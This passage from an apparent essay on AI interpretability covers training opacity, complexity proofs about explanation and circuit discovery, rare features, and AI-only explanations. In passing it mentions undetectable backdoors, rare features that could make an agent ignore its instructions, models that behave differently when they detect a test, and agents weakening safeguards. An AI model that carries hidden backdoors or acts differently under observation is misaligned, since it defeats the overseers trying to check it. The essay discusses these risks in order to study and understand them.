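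The second property is feedback, meaning that the change to each weight depends on the other weights, which are changing too. This also occurs in the nine-number network. When the weight on h2 was −1 and both inputs were on, the output was 1 instead of 0, so the algorithm lowered that weight by 0.2. If the weight on h1 had been 0.5 instead of 1, the output would have been (0.5 × 2) − 1 = 0, which is correct, and the algorithm would have left the weight on h2 alone. Nobody has found a manageable theory of how billions of weights develop together.

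Training is also sensitive to the data. An invisible change to one training picture can reverse a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test pictures.

Stein and Raidl accept that developers have complete access to the code, data and settings. These describe the training process exactly, and anyone with enough computing power can run it again. But even experts often have to run the training to find out what a new way of choosing the initial weights, or a new order for the data, will do. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, and that trying to reduce opacity might be "a pipe dream" unless people build interpretable models from the outset.

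That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Anyone can read the order of a shuffled pack of cards by turning them over, even though nobody could have predicted it from the way the pack was shuffled. Similarly, the initial weights may determine whether training produces the counting network or the comparing one, but a person can read either in a few minutes. The feedback also stops when training ends, because a network's weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

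Unpredictable training does cause other problems. A developer can't tell in advance whether the next model will have a fault that the last one lacked. Knowing a network's training history would also sometimes help to explain it, as when researchers traced Claude's replies in Russian to badly translated training examples. But they found those examples by searching the data, without tracking how any weight had changed.

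Even the learning process isn't completely opaque. Nanda and colleagues explained why their small network suddenly learned to add by measuring how much it relied on a few frequencies. Stein and Raidl recommend a similar approach, finding the right level of detail. Ecologists, for example, can describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall without following any individual animal.

### What mathematicians have proved hard

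Complexity theory, which studies how much work different problems require, has produced proofs about explanation. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, considered models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. For a lender's model, their questions would be roughly these:

- **Smallest change.** Could the applicant reverse the decision by changing at most k facts?
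- **Shortest sufficient reason.** Is there a set of at most k facts that settles the decision, whatever the other facts are?
- **Counting.** Of all the possible applicants who share certain facts, how many would the model approve?

| Question | Decision tree | Single perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | easy | easy | hard |
| Shortest sufficient reason | hard | easy | harder still |
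| Counting | easy | hard | hard |

"Easy" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method can guarantee this for every model of that type, unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are false. The best known is that P ≠ NP, which implies that some puzzles are far harder to solve than to check.

Neural networks are hard to explain in this sense because people can build logic out of neurons. In the nine-number network, h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is 1 only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". ReLU(1 − x) computes "not". With enough such neurons, someone could build a network that outputs 1 only when its inputs are a correct answer to a difficult logic puzzle. Suppose it outputs 0 when all inputs are off. Asking whether any change to the inputs would turn the output on is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.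 A method that could quickly answer this question for every network would also quickly solve every such puzzle.

The table lists a hard question even for decision trees, which people usually consider interpretable, so a model can have hard questions in this sense without being a black box. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one. The hard questions can also be easy in the cases people care about. A loan applicant, for example, might want to know whether changing one or two facts would get her the loan, but would probably have little use for an answer that required changing 40. If the lender's model uses 100 yes-or-no facts, there are 5,050 ways to change one or two of them, and a computer can try them all.

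Mechanistic interpretability studies the parts of the network instead of the inputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits in networks made of ordinary layers of neurons. One problem they considered is to find, for a given network and a single input, a circuit of at most a given number of neurons that produces the same output by itself. They proved that many versions of this problem are hard, even for networks with few layers. Many remain hard even if researchers accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one, or a method that sometimes fails.

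Even a small language model has too many possible circuits to test them all. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 in total. A circuit can include or leave out each head, so there are 2^144 possible sets of heads, or about 2 × 10^43. At a billion sets a second, testing them all would take about 7 × 10^26 years.

But a huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a search hard. If every head worked independently, researchers could switch off one at a time and finish after 144 tests. This fails when heads can replace each other, as in the network that needs either A or B, where switching off just one neuron changes nothing. Testing every pair of heads would take 10,296 runs and every group of three another 487,344, which is still practical, but testing larger groups soon takes an impossible number of runs.

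Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some more modest goals are achievable. One is to find a working circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without, even if others are unnecessary. In the network that adds modulo 113, researchers could switch off the 512 neurons one by one until the answer changed, then switch the last one back on. That takes at most 512 runs, compared with 2^512 possible circuits. The remaining circuit might be much bigger than necessary, and a different order might give a different circuit, but researchers would know one place where they could break the behaviour.

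All these hardness proofs concern the worst case. They show that no method works quickly on *every* network, including one built from logic puzzles to be difficult. Training may produce networks that are much easier to explain, as it did for addition modulo 113. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. Adolfi and colleagues defend theirs, partly because existing methods often find circuits that disagree with each other or don't reflect how the network works, which suggests to them that real networks are hard to explain too. But poor methods could also explain those failures. Researchers are still looking for more rigorous methods, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims at automated circuit discovery "with provable guarantees".

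Cryptographers have shown that someone can hide a backdoor in certain kinds of model so well that, under standard assumptions, nobody could feasibly detect it even by reading all the weights.

### Features too rare to find

A network may also contain features that appear too rarely for researchers to notice. In a July 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah compared these to dark matter, which astronomers know only from its effects. Anthropic's sparse autoencoder had found 13 million features in Claude, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Claude could also answer questions about Olah himself, though the researchers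 were a long way from finding a feature for him.

Autoencoders learn from examples, so rare features are very hard for them to learn. If a feature is active once in a billion tokens, a sample of ten million tokens has only about a 1% chance of containing an example, and even ten billion tokens would contain only about ten. Olah suggested informally that features below some level of rarity might be effectively impossible to detect unless someone found a method that was orders of magnitude more efficient. He left open whether anyone would find one.

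The argument assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. Recent work on neurons suggests that models may instead recall a fact by combining neurons for related things, in which case there may be far fewer features to find. To learn how a model represents a certain coffee shop, researchers can also write a thousand sentences about it, rather than wait for a rare feature to turn up in a random sample. Goodfire's agents did something like this when they wrote texts to make particular neurons fire.

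Writing text to trigger a rare feature only works when researchers know what to write about. Olah considers rare features less important because they seldom matter, which is true for a model's average performance. But a feature that activates once in a billion tokens and makes an agent ignore its instructions could matter a great deal for safety. Researchers who had never seen that happen would have no reason to write the text that triggers it. Rarity may therefore keep some dangerous features hidden for a long time, but the problem is finding them. Once researchers have an input that activates one, they can study it like any other feature.

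### Ideas that people don't have

Researchers could in principle find every feature and still not understand some of them. "This text is in French" is a useful label because people already know what French is, but a network might have learned a feature for which people have no concept.

Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to solve physics problems in ways that physicists can't understand, probably soon. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, reports that he calls this the "dystopia of future science". He finds it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, but he doesn't think it is inevitable. He hopes new tools, perhaps based on AI themselves,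 could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind and her colleagues have tested whether people can learn a network's ideas. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. They searched its activations for ideas that rarely appear in human games, then made puzzles from positions where AlphaZero's best move depended on one of those ideas. Four leading grandmasters solved some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

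Nobody explained the ideas to the grandmasters in words. Kim drew on the educational theory of the "zone of proximal development", the range of things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. An idea too far beyond what the grandmasters already know would be useless to them, however important it is to AlphaZero's play.

All four players did better on the final puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the thinking behind the moves. But with only four players, there was a 1 in 16 chance that all of them would improve even if each was equally likely to improve or get worse. Practice with this sort of puzzle may also have helped. And as Newsroom America notes, it is hard to judge how completely the players understood the ideas.

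Still, the result counts against the view that people can never learn a concept they lack. But chess is a favourable case, because players can try out a new idea and see whether it wins. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and a physicist who could give the right answer without explaining it wouldn't satisfy other physicists. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, and Kim's team had chosen ideas that seemed teachable, which would have excluded any idea that nobody could learn.

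### The case for a temporary gap

The best reason to think the gap is temporary is that researchers have complete access to the networks they study. They can repeat any experiment exactly and undo any change they make.

Researchers have also explained things that once looked hopeless, using only the access they already had. The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 seemed to respond to unrelated things until Cammarata's team studied the same weights with better tools and a better question, and found that it detected V shapes. Such cases show that a long failure to understand something is poor evidence that nobody can. But these are only the successes, and they don't show that every other puzzling neuron can be explained.

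In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, a study of the geopolitics of AI, Tran (2026) takes the opposite view, calling opacity "a structural and enduring property" of large networks. Tran argues that a network's outputs come from many scattered statistical patterns and that explanations seldom match human ideas. One of Tran's examples is a classifier that mistook huskies for wolves because of the snow in the background, but this supports the opposing view at least as well, since researchers found the cause and anyone can understand it. Tran also says the outputs are not reproducible because models choose them partly at random. A researcher can avoid this by looking at the probabilities before the random choice or by reusing the same random numbers.

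Tran's economic argument is more convincing. Companies compete to release capable models quickly, and explaining them takes time and money. Governments that regard AI as a strategic asset may also prefer secrecy. A network could therefore remain unexplained for as long as people use it, even if explaining it were possible. Tran concludes that regulators should rely on audits and certification, as they do when they approve drugs whose workings are not fully understood. That would be sensible even if the gap were temporary, because people have to make decisions about models before it closes.

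AI could reduce the work needed to explain machine learning systems, and AI agents already do some interpretability research. But a faster researcher still couldn't choose between two explanations that predict the same result for every experiment anyone can do. An AI might also find explanations that are correct but too complicated for people to understand.

### Would an explanation that only an AI can follow count?

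Humphreys defines a process as opaque relative to a particular agent. If an AI understood a network that no person did, the network would still be just as opaque to people.

Such an explanation could still be useful, because people can test it without understanding it. Suppose an AI studies one of OpenAI's agents and reports that suppressing 400 specific neurons will make the agent ask before weakening a safeguard. Engineers could suppress those neurons and see whether the agent asks. They could also have the AI predict how the agent will respond to a thousand new instructions and count the wrong predictions. If the AI predicted well, they would have a reason to trust it in similar cases, much as anaesthetists trust doses that have worked before.

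But the engineers would then have to judge the explaining AI by its record, as they did the original system. That record wouldn't cover unfamiliar situations, and a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test might also explain differently. A loan applicant would be no better off, because she couldn't use a reason she can't follow to find out whether the lender made a mistake or what she could change.

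Krenn's idea of manageable pieces offers a middle way between these extremes. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, far too many for anyone to read about. If an AI sorted their descriptions into groups of ten, summarised each group, and repeated this with the summaries until one was left, it would take six rounds. A person who doubted something in the final summary could trace it down to the neurons by reading about 60 short texts.

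No one would understand the whole network at once, but people could check any part of it, roughly as engineers do with an airliner. This would work only if the AI's summaries were accurate. If each summary independently had a 95% chance of being accurate, all six in a chain would be accurate only 74% of the time. The AI would have to do considerably better than that before anyone could rely on its explanation of why an agent had weakened a safeguard, and people would need a way to measure its accuracy.
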